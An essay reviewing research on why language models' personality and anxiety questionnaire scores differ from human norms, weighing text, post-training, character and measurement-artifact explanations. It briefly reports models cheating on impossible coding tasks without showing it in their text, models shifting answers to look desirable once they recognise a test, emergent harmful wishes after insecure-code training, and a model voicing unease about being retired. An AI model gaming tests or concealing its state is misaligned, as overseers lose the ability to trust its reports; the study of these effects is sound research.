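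Barua and colleagues' puzzle depends on treating the training text and the character the model plays as the same thing. Average text contains people who would score 4.5 and others who would score 2, and it doesn't determine which of them will answer a questionnaire given to a product called GPT-4. In *Story Imprinting*, the same trained model showed different habits depending on a line of instructions. The training text was the same in both cases, so it can't have determined the result by itself.

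Pretraining can still influence the result when post-training is held constant. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, inserted short first-person reflections on right and wrong into about 10 per cent of pretraining documents. An AI model wrote the reflections from a list of principles, and each followed a marker that would later introduce the assistant's replies. The researchers trained some models on the reflections from the start of pretraining and others only near the end, then gave all the models the same post-training.

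The models that had seen the reflections from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while those that saw them only late, or never, put learning and creativity first. On moral dilemmas, the advantage of starting early grew from about 4 percentage points in a 1.7-billion-parameter model to 19 in a 3-billion-parameter model, which also had five times as much pretraining text. But the benefits also depended on the post-training that attached the assistant to the planted character, and they shrank when the replies used in that training didn't match the character.

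Truthfulness in a dilemma is not the same as honesty-humility, and these reflections were machine-written for the purpose. But the study does show that post-training can be an incomplete explanation of an assistant's values, since the same post-training produced different assistants depending on their pretraining.

### What the account adds, and what would count against it

Comparing scores before and after post-training cannot distinguish the character account from the post-training account, because both predict that the scores will change. It seems better to look at which stage of training suppresses bad traits, though studies disagree about this. Lee and colleagues found that almost all of the change in Tulu2's TRAIT scores happened during instruction tuning. In OLMo-3, Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that instruction tuning weakened only the impoliteness vector, and that the effects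 of the evil and sycophancy vectors fell when preference training began.

TRAIT measures which option a model chooses without intervention, while steering measures how far an intervention can shift the model. The character account gives some reason to expect that these two measures won't always change together. In the example with the scrupulous adviser, the first ten replies raise the expected score from 3.31 to 4.39. Ten more raise it only to 4.50, but they increase the odds in favor of the adviser from about 10:1 to more than 10,000:1. Early training would therefore change the model's answers, while later training would mainly make the character harder to shift.

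That fits Tulu2's scores well, but OLMo-3's less well. Resistance should have grown during OLMo-3's instruction tuning too, yet the evil vector had a somewhat stronger effect afterwards. Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute this to vectors being easier to extract from instruction-tuned models. A simpler explanation, which doesn't involve characters, is that different preference data could easily have different effects. The preferred and rejected replies in Tulu2's preference data hardly differed on any trait, whereas OLMo-3's data, which *Alignment Pretraining* reused, include about 26,000 pairs chosen for safety. Applying both measures to OLMo-3 after each training stage would show whether the studies disagree.

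The character account adds more when training has effects that nobody would expect from the examples alone. Marks and colleagues describe a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, saying that the United States had 38 states. Rewarding old bird names does not obviously reward old geography, but the two are connected in human text because the same writers used both. Similarly, a model trained to write insecure code without being asked began to express a wish to harm people, but a model trained on the same code with prompts that explicitly requested it did not. According to the character account, this is because only the unrequested sabotage suggests a malicious author. A sceptic could reply that the second model had just learned to write bad code on request.

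This implies that post-training should also bring in whatever personality traits accompany helpfulness in text, wanted or not. If cautious, apologetic people in books tend to be worriers, that would help explain the anxiety that Barua and colleagues suspected was a side effect of training for caution. The post-training account allows for such side effects but gives no way to predict which will appear.

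If the model can play every kind of person, the character account can explain any set of scores, because some character will match them. Marks and colleagues accept that behaviour unlike any human or fictional character would count against their view. However, they attribute the examples they discuss, such as a model that contradicts itself about whether 3 + 5 = 8, to the network's failure to portray the assistant well. To make the account testable, its proponents have to specify the character before anyone sees the scores.

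One of their observations is evidence against a strict version of this view. They wrote a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes and one it strongly dislikes, and stopped just before the outcome. The model continued with the outcome that led to the preferred task 88 per cent of the time, and with the other outcome 1 per cent of the time. Its base model gave each outcome roughly even odds. The assistant's preferences should not have affected what the model wrote as the user, so post-training had apparently changed the simulator as well as the character.

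A cleaner test would use a base model, which has had no post-training. Developers once made rudimentary assistants from such models by putting sample conversations in the prompt, fourteen of them in one early case that Marks and colleagues mention. A researcher could do the same with a current base model and give it the HEXACO-100, then repeat the test with sample conversations that feature a boastful salesman or an ordinary office worker. The character account predicts that the assistant will score high on honesty-humility and the other two will score lower. If all three scored near 3.3 even though the model clearly understood the statements, post-training would have to be doing more than selecting a character.

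## The case that the scores reflect the test

The text, post-training and character accounts all try to explain the trait that a model's score is supposed to measure. According to the measurement account, nobody has shown that the score measures a trait. A questionnaire turns any set of answers into a number, even those of a model that always picks option A. Before trying to explain GPT-4's honesty, researchers should show that the HEXACO measures honesty in GPT-4.

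Psychologists call the formal version of this requirement measurement invariance. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing against giving human tests to AI, defines it by the condition

$$F(X\mid \xi,g)=F(X\mid \xi)$$

where $X$ stands for the answers, $\xi$ for the respondent's level of the trait, $g$ for the group the respondent belongs to, and $F$ for the distribution of answers. Two respondents with the same level of honesty should be equally likely to give any set of answers, even if one is a person and the other a model. Nobody can observe the trait level directly, but researchers can look for particular ways in which the condition fails.

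### Agreeing with opposite statements

One way is agreeing with a statement whatever its content. People do this too, and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of around 10 per cent for the size of the effect. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, write a respondent's answer to statement $j$ as

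$$x_j=m+k_j(\theta-m)+b+\varepsilon_j$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta$ is the trait, $b$ is a leaning towards high or low answers and $\varepsilon_j$ is noise. The sign $k_j$ is $+1$ for an ordinary statement and $-1$ for a reversed one. If a share $p$ of the statements is reversed, the score after reverse-scoring is, apart from noise,

$$\theta+(1-2p)\,b$$

With no reversed statements, the whole leaning goes into the score. With half of them reversed, it cancels out.

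In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), Sühr, Samadi and colleagues measured this leaning with a 50-statement Big Five questionnaire that over a million people had taken online. They subtracted the average score on reversed statements from the average on ordinary ones, which gives $2b$. The human average was close to zero. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both scored 1.5, and models often agreed with opposite statements, such as being introverted and being extraverted. GPT-4 scored 0.6, which was higher than 89 per cent of people but not significantly outside the human range.

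A leaning towards agreement can't explain GPT-4's honesty-humility score. The HEXACO-100 reverses about half of each trait's statements, so a leaning of 0.3 points would move the score by less than 0.1. Even a respondent who gave the same digit to every statement would score between 2.5 and 3.5, and GPT-4's averages were 4.30 or higher. The Dirty Dozen, the Dark Triad questionnaire, has no reversed statements, so a leaning towards agreement would have raised GPT-4's Machiavellianism score, but it was about half the human mean.

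Meyer and colleagues found a much bigger problem when they compared models with one another. They gave 56 instruction-tuned models a 300-statement Big Five questionnaire that 20,993 people had also completed. An anxious person tends to agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool", so average answers to ordinary and reversed statements should be negatively correlated across people. For the five traits, the correlations ranged from −0.82 to −0.69 across people, but from 0.61 to 0.81 across models. Models that agreed more with the ordinary statements also tended to agree more with the reversed ones. The team calculated that this leaning accounted for 81 to 90 per cent of the variation between models, compared with 9 to 16 per cent between people. Five of the models gave the same answer to every statement.

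Some models leaned towards high answers and others towards low ones. A model that leans towards low answers would get a low score on any Dark Triad questionnaire without reversed statements, so those scores deserve more suspicion than HEXACO scores. Ten proprietary models, including three versions of GPT-5.4 and three Claude models, leaned less than the open ones. They leaned as much as the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but about twice as much on openness and extraversion.

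The percentages describe differences between models, though, and the question here is why models differ from people. Suppose all 56 models had a true honesty-humility level of 4.5. The leaning would then account for all the variation between them, even though every model was far above the human norm. Meyer and colleagues give good reason not to rank models by their published profiles, but their argument is weaker against a large deviation from the human norm on a balanced scale.

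Their results also weaken a common defence of these scores, which is that a model's answers are consistent. Across 29 scales and tasks, the models looked more consistent when there were fewer reversed items, with a correlation of −0.95. On scales with almost no reversed items, the usual measure of internal consistency reached 0.85 to 0.96, which psychologists would normally read as a sign of a coherent trait. But the models' answers to different items were hardly correlated on balanced scales.

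### Option order, wording and refusals

Lee and colleagues designed TRAIT partly because models did so badly on ordinary self-report questionnaires. They compared TRAIT with two Big Five questionnaires, the BFI and the IPIP-NEO, and with the Short Dark Triad. The figures below are percentages averaged over GPT-3.5 and seven small open models.

| Test | Refusals in free text | Answers changed by reversing the options | By changing the prompt | By paraphrasing the item |
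|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFI | 53.9 | 62.0 | 37.2 | 22.9 |
| IPIP-NEO | 49.5 | 62.3 | 44.5 | 24.5 |
| Short Dark Triad | 45.7 | 66.5 | 54.7 | 27.3 |
| TRAIT, Big Five | 3.1 | 33.5 | 31.6 | 24.5 |
| TRAIT, Dark Triad | 3.3 | 28.2 | 28.1 | 16.8 |

Reversing the options on the self-report questionnaires, so that the list started with "very disagree" instead of "very agree", changed almost two-thirds of the answers. If any different rating counts as a change, a model picking at random from five ratings would change 80 per cent of its answers, so these models were not very far from guessing.

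A model that favours the first option will agree with every statement when "agree" is listed first and disagree with every statement when "disagree" is. On a scale balanced with reversed statements, it will score near the middle either way. On a scale without them, it could score very high or very low, depending on the order of the options. Changes in wording have no known directional effect and mostly add noise, which also pulls scores towards the midpoint. These errors are unlikely to produce a 4.5 on honesty-humility.

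Refusals remove answers, which can raise or lower a score. If a model refuses half the statements on a scale and averages 4 out of 5 on the rest, its average with every statement answered could be anywhere from 2.5 to 4.5. GPT-4 completed the HEXACO only once at temperature 0.0, in a rare run where it agreed to answer, and that run may not be typical.

*Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) avoided most of this problem by using a prompt that resembled computer code, which produced 387 usable questionnaires from GPT-4 in 401 attempts. GPT-4's honesty-humility scores were still no lower than people's, so selection through refusals probably doesn't fully explain the high scores. Meyer and colleagues restricted the open models to valid answers, which removes the selection but means the score includes answers that a model might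 otherwise have refused to give.

### Models that recognise the test

Social desirability bias, unlike agreement and option-order effects, depends on what a statement means. Reversed statements therefore offer little protection against it, because a respondent who wants to look honest will agree with the ordinary statements and disagree with the reversed ones. Of the errors discussed here, this one could most easily produce a score of 4.5.

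In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024), Salecha, Ireland and colleagues tested for social desirability bias by varying how many of a Big Five questionnaire's 100 questions they put in each prompt. They started a new session for each batch so that the model could not see earlier batches. GPT-4's scores on the 1-to-5 scale changed as follows:

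| Trait | One question per prompt | Twenty per prompt | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

Scores on every trait moved in the desirable direction, by 1.20 human standard deviations on average. With ten questions per prompt instead of twenty, the average shift was 1.06 for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.18 for Llama 2. Given five questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify them as part of a personality survey more than 90 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for GPT-3.5.

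A tendency to agree with every statement explains at most part of the shift. When Salecha and colleagues reversed every statement in the questionnaire, GPT-4's average shift fell to 0.54 standard deviations. Paraphrasing the statements made little difference, so the shift didn't depend on their exact wording.

Barua and colleagues put all their questions in one text file, the kind of presentation that produces the largest shift. Nobody has repeated the batch experiment with honesty-humility. If that trait shifted by the same 1.20 standard deviations, it would account for about three-quarters of GPT-4's deviation at temperature 1.0.

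GPT-4's scores from single questions may be no more accurate a measure of its personality than its scores from many questions at once. A single statement gives a model very little context, and 3 is a safe answer. Twenty statements might bring out the assistant character more strongly, as the character account would suggest. But telling GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five survey shifted its answers to single questions by about as much as showing it five questions at once. Recognising the test therefore seems to matter, whatever character the model is playing.

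Newer models can reproduce much of the wording and scoring of these tests. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on four published questionnaires. The models nearly always identified the trait a statement measured, and GPT-5 filled in 79 per cent of the missing key words. When the researchers asked for a particular score on a statement, GPT-5 missed it by 0.10 points on average, compared with 1.73 for random answers on a five-point scale.

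Some of this is ordinary comprehension, since a model doesn't need to have seen a questionnaire to connect "talkative" with extraversion. When Han and colleagues gave models only an item's number and asked for its text, the average model's attempt was about as close to the original as a short definition of the trait would be. They didn't check whether familiarity with a test changes a model's scores when it isn't asked to aim for a particular score. Familiarity doesn't by itself push scores in a particular direction, but it makes desirable answers easier to give.

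### Choosing between equally flattering statements

A questionnaire can make it harder for respondents to flatter themselves by having them choose between two statements that are about equally desirable. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) built 30 such pairs for *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*. One pair is "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure", and another is "Get back at others" and "Shirk my duties". Two models had rated the desirability of each statement from 1 to 9, and the ratings within a pair never differed by more than 0.18.

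The researchers tested nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model played 50 invented people with known Big Five profiles, once when told to answer honestly and once when told to make a really good impression. With ordinary ratings, the second instruction produced a significant shift in the desirable direction in all 45 combinations of model and trait. With matched pairs, only 4 of the 45 shifts were significant.

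The other 41 shifts weren't necessarily zero. With 50 invented people and a correction for the number of comparisons, the significance test would often miss a shift smaller than about half a standard deviation. This is the standard deviation of the shifts themselves, so the figure isn't comparable with Salecha's. By the paper's own classification, the average shift was usually between negligible and moderate. The pairs also recovered the invented people's profiles somewhat less accurately than the ratings did.

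The experiment measures how well models can fake when told to, rather than how much they flatter themselves unprompted. It shows that recent models can make their scores much more desirable when the test uses ratings. But matched pairs also have a weakness when used to explain a "nice" profile, because a respondent who really was kind, diligent and calm would find both statements in most pairs equally true, and would answer much like a good faker. Matching statements for desirability therefore removes some of the evidence of real virtue along with the pretence.

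### Whether the answers group as people's do

If a questionnaire measures the same trait in models as in people, answers to related statements should be correlated in both. People who say they wouldn't flatter a boss for a promotion also tend to say they wouldn't steal a million dollars, which is why psychologists put both statements under honesty-humility. Factor analysis finds such groups of statements from the answers alone.

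Peereboom and colleagues applied this analysis to the HEXACO-60. Based on the answers of 365 British people, the statements formed roughly the expected groups, though a few fell outside their expected group and there was an extra seventh group. For both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the first group consisted almost entirely of reversed statements, whatever they were about. GPT-4's answers produced small groups of honesty-humility and emotionality statements, but most of the structure was arbitrary. The answers of a newer version, GPT-4 Turbo, varied too little for the analysis to work.

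GPT-3.5 also had a combination of traits that would be strange in a person. Runs that scored higher on honesty-humility also scored higher on psychopathy, entitlement and cruelty, with correlations of about 0.4. In people these correlations were between −0.33 and −0.57, and in GPT-4 they were weakly negative.

This evidence depends on treating 400 runs of one model as if they were 400 people. If GPT-4 is more like a single respondent, its runs are more like one person filling in the form 400 times, and the small differences between them needn't follow the pattern of differences between people. The average over those runs could still be informative. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, though they would expect honesty and the dark traits to move in opposite directions either way.

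Sühr and colleagues partly avoided this problem by giving models a different persona for each of 100 questionnaires, and still did not find the five human groups. More recent results are more favorable to the questionnaires. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports that when models were assigned personas, the internal consistency of their Big Five answers exceeded human levels on four of the five traits on average. Internal consistency is a weaker requirement than reproducing the human groups, and results from assigned personas don't establish that the default assistant has a personality of the same kind.

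### Whether the answers predict behaviour

A personality score is more useful if it predicts what the respondent does. *The Personality Illusion* compared 12 instruction-tuned models' questionnaire scores with their behaviour on tasks adapted from psychology. One was a card game that measured how much risk the models took. Others measured social bias, whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy, and whether it abandoned a moral judgement after a user disagreed.

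Only about 24 per cent of the links between traits and behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52 per cent ran in the direction found in people, against 50 per cent expected by chance. The share was higher for larger models (68 per cent for GPT-4o and 82 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B), but only the Qwen result was clearly above chance. Giving models an agreeable persona strongly raised their agreeableness scores but had little consistent effect on how often they gave in to the user.

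Much of this analysis covered one model at a time, relating small differences in its scores across prompts, temperatures and repeated runs to differences in its behaviour. An instruction-tuned model's scores vary little under those conditions, so a weak link to behaviour is unsurprising. Comparing different models is a fairer test of whether a high average score is related to behaviour.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared models' descriptions of themselves with their behaviour. Its questions were written for language models, such as whether they refuse too much or add needless disclaimers, which avoids the objection that human questionnaires ask about parties and jobs. People rated samples of each model's behaviour, and the correlation between their ratings and the models' self-descriptions averaged only 0.09.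 The highest correlation was 0.40, for verbosity. Inconsistent rating does not fully explain the low average, because the human ratings correlated at 0.51 with those of models acting as judges.

Sometimes a model's behaviour matches its questionnaire answers because those answers are still in the conversation. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* found that several models resisted deferring to users while their answers were part of the text they were continuing, but deferred often in a separate session. None of these studies compared GPT-4's honesty-humility score with how honestly it behaves, but models' self-descriptions have predicted behaviour poorly enough elsewhere that the score shouldn't be treated as a measure of its conduct.

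### A bias that people have too

People also present themselves well on questionnaires and have written a lot about making a good impression. A model could learn social desirability bias from human text just as it learns grammar. The measurement account would then need the text account to explain where the bias came from.

However, human norms already include the bias toward flattering self-description, because the people in the norm samples were describing themselves too. If a model learned the bias at its usual human strength, the bias would roughly cancel out when researchers compared the model's score with the norm. The bias can produce a deviation only if the model's self-descriptions are more flattering than those people give in an ordinary survey.

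Okada and colleagues found that when models were told to make a good impression, their scores shifted about as much as those of people given similar instructions, though the human figures came from studies using other questionnaires. People in a norm sample normally aren't told to do this. If a model answers every personality survey as a job applicant might, its scores could therefore differ from the norm even though people sometimes answer the same way.

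It is unclear why a model would treat surveys that way. People may publish more flattering questionnaire answers than they give in private, which would favour the text account. Training towards pleasing answers or selecting an assistant character who always behaves well at work could have the same effect. Running Salecha and colleagues' experiment on a base model would help to separate these possibilities. A large shift in the answers between one question and twenty would suggest that pretraining alone can produce an exaggerated version of the bias.

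### The raised anxiety score

Social desirability bias would lower anxiety scores, so it doesn't explain GPT-4's elevated one. GPT-4's neuroticism score fell when it saw more questions at once, yet its anxiety score was elevated even though Barua and colleagues showed it the whole inventory. *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) found the expected fall in ChatGPT. One configuration reached the range for moderate anxiety when the questions came one at a time, but most configurations scored zero when shown the whole questionnaire. Gemini's anxiety scores stayed high even with the whole questionnaire in view, so social desirability bias doesn't explain them either.

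A bias towards higher numbers would raise GPT-4's score on the Beck Anxiety Inventory, since every rating counts in the same direction. But the depression inventory's items also all count in one direction, and GPT-4's depression scores were low. The anxiety inventory asks for a rating of each symptom, while the depression inventory offers four statements to choose from. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias is most stable within a single questionnaire and less stable across different kinds, so GPT-4 could have answered near the middle of the anxiety scale while choosing the healthiest statements about depression. That would fit both scores, but it assumes a different bias for each inventory, and nobody has measured either one in GPT-4.

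## Depression and anxiety scores

Barua and colleagues thought that human text could explain GPT-4's low depression scores but not its moderate anxiety. If they were right, the two results would be strong evidence against the text explanation, because the same text has to produce both. But their argument assumes that GPT-4 scored higher on anxiety than people do, and the numbers behind its score make that doubtful.

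### The arithmetic of the Beck totals

GPT-4's mean depression score at the highest temperature, 1.0, was 11.80 over five runs, but one of those runs scored 53. The other four averaged 1.5, and given the reported standard deviation of 23.08, their scores must have been either 0, 0, 3 and 3 or 0, 1, 1 and 4. GPT-4 therefore reported almost no depression in four of the five runs. Plenty of healthy people would score about the same, so the anxiety score most needs explaining.

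On the anxiety inventory, a respondent whose answers average 1.5, the midpoint of the scale, scores 31.5 across the 21 items, well inside the moderate band of 22 to 35. GPT-4 averaged 30.25 at temperatures 0.0 and 0.5, or 1.44 per item. Rating twelve items 1 and nine items 2, for example, would give a score of 30.

A respondent who stays near the middle of the scale looks average on most HEXACO scales, where human averages are also near the middle, but looks anxious on the anxiety inventory. The non-clinical group with a mean of 11.02 averaged only about 0.5 per item, so almost half or more of its answers must have been 0.

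GPT-4 wasn't picking ratings at random. Random answers would also produce totals averaging 31.5, but with a standard deviation of about 5.1 between runs. GPT-4's standard deviations were 1.39 and 2.50 at the two lower temperatures, so it seems to have given much the same middling answers each time.

At temperature 1.0, the mean fell to 22.38, barely inside the moderate band. This was about 1.1 standard deviations above the non-clinical mean, compared with 1.8 at the lower temperatures. Many of the less probable ratings must have been zeros for the mean to fall this far. The scores at 0.0 and 0.5 were therefore higher partly because the program favored the most probable rating at those settings.

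Most of the items name bodily symptoms, such as numbness, trembling hands or a pounding heart. GPT-4 has no body, so the literally correct answer to these is 0. If 14 of the 21 items are bodily (a few could be classified either way), the other seven can contribute at most 21 points, so a total of 30 includes at least nine points for symptoms GPT-4 could not have had. It must have answered as a person might, or rated the items without regard to whether they applied to it.

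### Two checks on the reported figures

The anxiety means don't fit the planned five runs per temperature. The mean of five whole-number totals must end in .0, .2, .4, .6 or .8, but the reported means are 30.25, 30.25 and 22.38. The smallest numbers of runs that match both the means and the standard deviations are eight, four and eight, respectively. Barua and colleagues don't explain why the number of runs would differ from the plan. The depression figures do fit five runs each.

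A scoring error could also explain GPT-4's high scores. If GPT-4 numbered its answers from 1 to 4 and nobody corrected for this, every total would be 21 points too high. The corrected mean at the lower temperatures would be 9.25, slightly below the non-clinical mean.

The published numbers rule out a scale of 1 to 4, at least for temperature 1.0. On that scale, a complete questionnaire would total at least 21. Eight totals of at least 21 with a mean of 22.38 could have a standard deviation of at most 3.9, but the reported one is 6.50. Some totals must have been below 21, so the answers evidently started at 0.

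GPT-4 scored above the non-clinical mean, but the measurement account explains much of the gap at the two lower temperatures even if GPT-4 has no tendency to worry. It can also explain the low scores on the depression inventory, but only if GPT-4 handled its written statements differently, which nobody has tested.

### Whether text could convey raised anxiety

The studies of corpora described earlier didn't measure anxiety, but nothing in them supports Barua and colleagues' view that an anxious corpus is inconceivable.

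There is some reason to expect human text to overrepresent symptoms of depression and anxiety. People write about a pounding heart when they or their fictional characters have one, but they rarely mention a normal heartbeat. A model that learned how common symptoms are from how often people mention them would therefore overestimate how common they are.

However, people also write about despair more readily than about its absence, so the same bias should raise depression scores. GPT-4's depression scores were high in only one of fifteen runs. Training on human text can explain both results only if the corpus exaggerates anxiety but not depression, and no one has shown that such a corpus exists.

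*Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias* (Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence that less heavily trained models score high on anxiety. The researchers gave twelve models the STICSA, a questionnaire with 21 statements, such as "I feel agonized over my problems", that respondents rate from 1 (almost never) to 4 (almost always). They presented one statement at a time at temperature 0, with the four options in all 24 orders, and repeated the test with reworded statements.

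Only six models answered consistently enough to keep. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude-1 did not differ significantly from a human sample, while Google's text-bison-1 scored lower. GPT-3 (3.14) and Falcon-40b-instruct (3.21), an open model from Abu Dhabi, scored higher. These were the only two of the six not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Coda-Forno and colleagues suggest that this kind of preference training may reduce anxious answers. If so, the models would have learned to give such answers from text. Barua conjectured the opposite, that OpenAI's engineering had made GPT-4 anxious.

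The comparison only weakly supports the text account. Both high scorers had already had instruction tuning, so neither was a base model, and the six models differed in much besides preference training. The two high scorers were also the least consistent of the six. To pass the consistency tests, a model needed a variance below 0.4 in its average score across the option orders and a correlation above 0.5 between its answers to the original and reworded statements. The two had variances of 0.36 and 0.39 and correlations of 0.53 and 0.51. The base version of Falcon failed both tests.

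Every STICSA statement counts towards anxiety, so a preference for answering "often" or "almost always" would also raise the score. That preference can't be the whole explanation, because the two models' scores depended on the text before each statement. The researchers put a short passage there, either a description of something that causes anxiety or a neutral fact, such as the origin of the chocolate chip cookie. Both models scored higher after the anxious passages than after the neutral ones, but no higher than with no passage, as if they were already answering like a worried speaker without one.

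In the other four models, the anxious passages raised scores above that level. The preceding text therefore changed scores even on a questionnaire about how someone generally feels, as the character account predicts.

GPT-4's results make it harder to treat its Beck score as a trait. It easily passed the consistency tests and scored close to people on the STICSA, but well above them on the Beck inventory. Barua's team showed GPT-4 the whole questionnaire at once, which usually makes it look less neurotic, so the difference in presentation should have lowered its Beck score.

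### Low anxiety in English and high neuroticism in Russian

Newer studies disagree more sharply. Chittem, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *SAC*, tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 163 statements covering the traits of the 16PF, an older sixteen-factor personality model. On a scale from 1 to 5, the three models scored 2.00, 2.20 and 1.70 for anxiety and between 4.60 and 5.00 for emotional stability. The researchers interpreted the overall pattern as deliberate shaping by developers who want calm, likeable assistants.

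Fedorinina and colleagues, by contrast, found high neuroticism in almost all of the 22 models they tested with the Eysenck Personality Inventory, a set of yes-or-no questions. Google's Gemma 3 and Sber's GigaChat scored highest, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-6-Luna scored lowest.

| Study | Questionnaire and language | Prompt | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barua and colleagues | Beck, English | Plain instructions | Severity bands | Moderate anxiety in GPT-4 |
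| Coda-Forno and colleagues | STICSA, English | One statement at a time | Human sample | Three models similar, two higher, one lower |
| Chittem and colleagues | 16PF statements, English | "Given a statement of you" | Scale midpoint | Low anxiety in all three models |
| Fedorinina and colleagues, direct access | Eysenck, Russian | "You are a human" | Range of the scale | High neuroticism in most models |
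| Fedorinina and colleagues, chat apps | Several, Russian | "You are a human" | The apps' 15 users | Less anxiety and depression than the users |

The choice of questionnaire probably explains part of the conflict. Every yes on the Eysenck neuroticism questions raises the score, so a model that tends to answer yes will look neurotic. The 16PF includes some reversed statements, where agreeing lowers the score. Fedorinina's team also used the BFI-2, a newer Big Five questionnaire in which half of the neuroticism statements are reversed. A model with a neurotic profile should score high on both the Eysenck and the BFI-2, while one that merely tends to answer yes should score high only on the Eysenck.

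The difference between the prompts matters more to the character account. Chittem's team presented each statement as one about "you", which an assistant can take to mean itself. Fedorinina's team told the models that they were a human taking a psychological questionnaire and should give the first answer that came to mind. A model that follows this instruction imitates a person, who would have worries, instead of describing a calm assistant. Some of the models' explanations mention simulating a hypothetical, well-balanced person, though these explanations may not reflect how the models arrived at their answers.

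Neither study used a proper human norm. Chittem's team compared scores with the midpoint of the scale, and Fedorinina's team converted every score to a percentage of the possible range, so "low" and "high" in these results don't mean lower and higher than people. Fedorinina's team also directly compared 15 Russian speakers with the chat apps they regularly used, and the models scored lower on anxiety and depression than their users. The sample was tiny and everyone in it was between 22 and 33, but this is the only part of the study that compares models with people, and its result is much closer to Chittem's.

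Language could contribute too, since Russian and English text may associate different traits with someone filling in a form. The two studies also had no models in common. Separating these explanations would require giving the same models the same questionnaire in both languages, with and without the instruction to be human.

In Fedorinina's results, models that scored high on one anxiety scale tended to score high on the others, with correlations from 0.44 to 0.76. The depression scales agreed less well, with correlations from 0.34 to 0.63, only one of which was statistically significant. The stronger agreement makes the anxiety scores look more like a property of the models than the depression scores do. But a general tendency to give high ratings could produce the same agreement, because nearly all the items on these anxiety scales are scored in the same direction.

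A few answers clearly came from a rule. OpenAI's o4-mini's explanation for one set of responses was that it had no real self and could not lie, so it had chosen 1 every time. In another explanation, the totals were zero because the model would not attribute a mental state without sufficient grounds. Answering 1 throughout gives 21 points on both Beck inventories, which is low anxiety but moderate depression in the bands Barua's team used. If every answer is 0, the profile is healthy. GPT-6-Luna showed no symptoms at all, which might reflect a calm character or a rule of this kind.

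### Emotion inside base and post-trained models

Researchers can also look for emotion in a network's activations, which avoids the rating scale. For *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) wrote 96 short scenes that imply an emotion without naming it, such as a table set for two beside a photograph and a small urn. A simple classifier used activations to separate these scenes from neutral ones, and did so almost perfectly for both the base and instruction-tuned versions of three small Llama and Gemma models.

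Identifying which of eight emotions a scene implied was harder, but instruction tuning didn't help. For Llama-3-8B, the classifier scored 0.988 on the base model and 0.981 on the tuned one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Pretraining therefore supplies the knowledge of emotion a model needs to write like an anxious or a depressed person. Keeman's experiment doesn't show which of the two the model will write like when it answers a questionnaire.

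Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) address that question more directly in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and averaged the model's activations for each emotion to find a direction that represents it. They then measured how active each direction was in the base and post-trained versions of the model just before the assistant began a reply.

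The base and post-trained models had similar patterns, with a correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. Post-training made directions such as gloomy, brooding, sad and vulnerable more active, and playful, enthusiastic and spiteful less active. When a user asked how Claude felt about being retired, the base model replied that it had no strong fear of being shut down, while the post-trained model wrote that there was "something unsettling about obsolescence".

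If OpenAI's post-training had done the same to GPT-4, it should have raised depression more than anxiety, since gloom and brooding are closer to low mood than to panic, but GPT-4 showed the opposite pattern. This is only weak evidence against a post-training explanation of GPT-4's anxiety, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a much later model from another company, and activations before a reply are not a questionnaire score. The Claude result does show that post-training doesn't necessarily make an assistant's emotional tone more cheerful, even when the company wants a pleasant product.

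Sofroniew and colleagues also found that a model's text can fail to reflect what is happening in the network. They gave Claude programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. It cheated in about 70 per cent of attempts when they strengthened the direction for desperation, compared with 5 per cent when they weakened it. Even with the direction strengthened, its text often showed no sign of desperation. A calm questionnaire answer is therefore weak evidence that the directions linked to fear or desperation are inactive.

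### Distress under repeated rejection

The clearest comparison between base and post-trained models concerns frustration rather than anxiety. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave models tasks such as unsolvable number puzzles and rejected every answer. Another model rated the distress in each reply from 0 to 10. After eight rounds, more than 70 per cent of conversations with Google's Gemma 3 27B had reached a score of 5 or higher. One reply apologised for an "absolutely abysmal performance", and others turned into capital letters and rows of sad faces. Google's Gemini models also had raised distress scores, but for every other model family tested, including Claude, GPT and Grok, fewer than 1 per cent of conversations reached 5.

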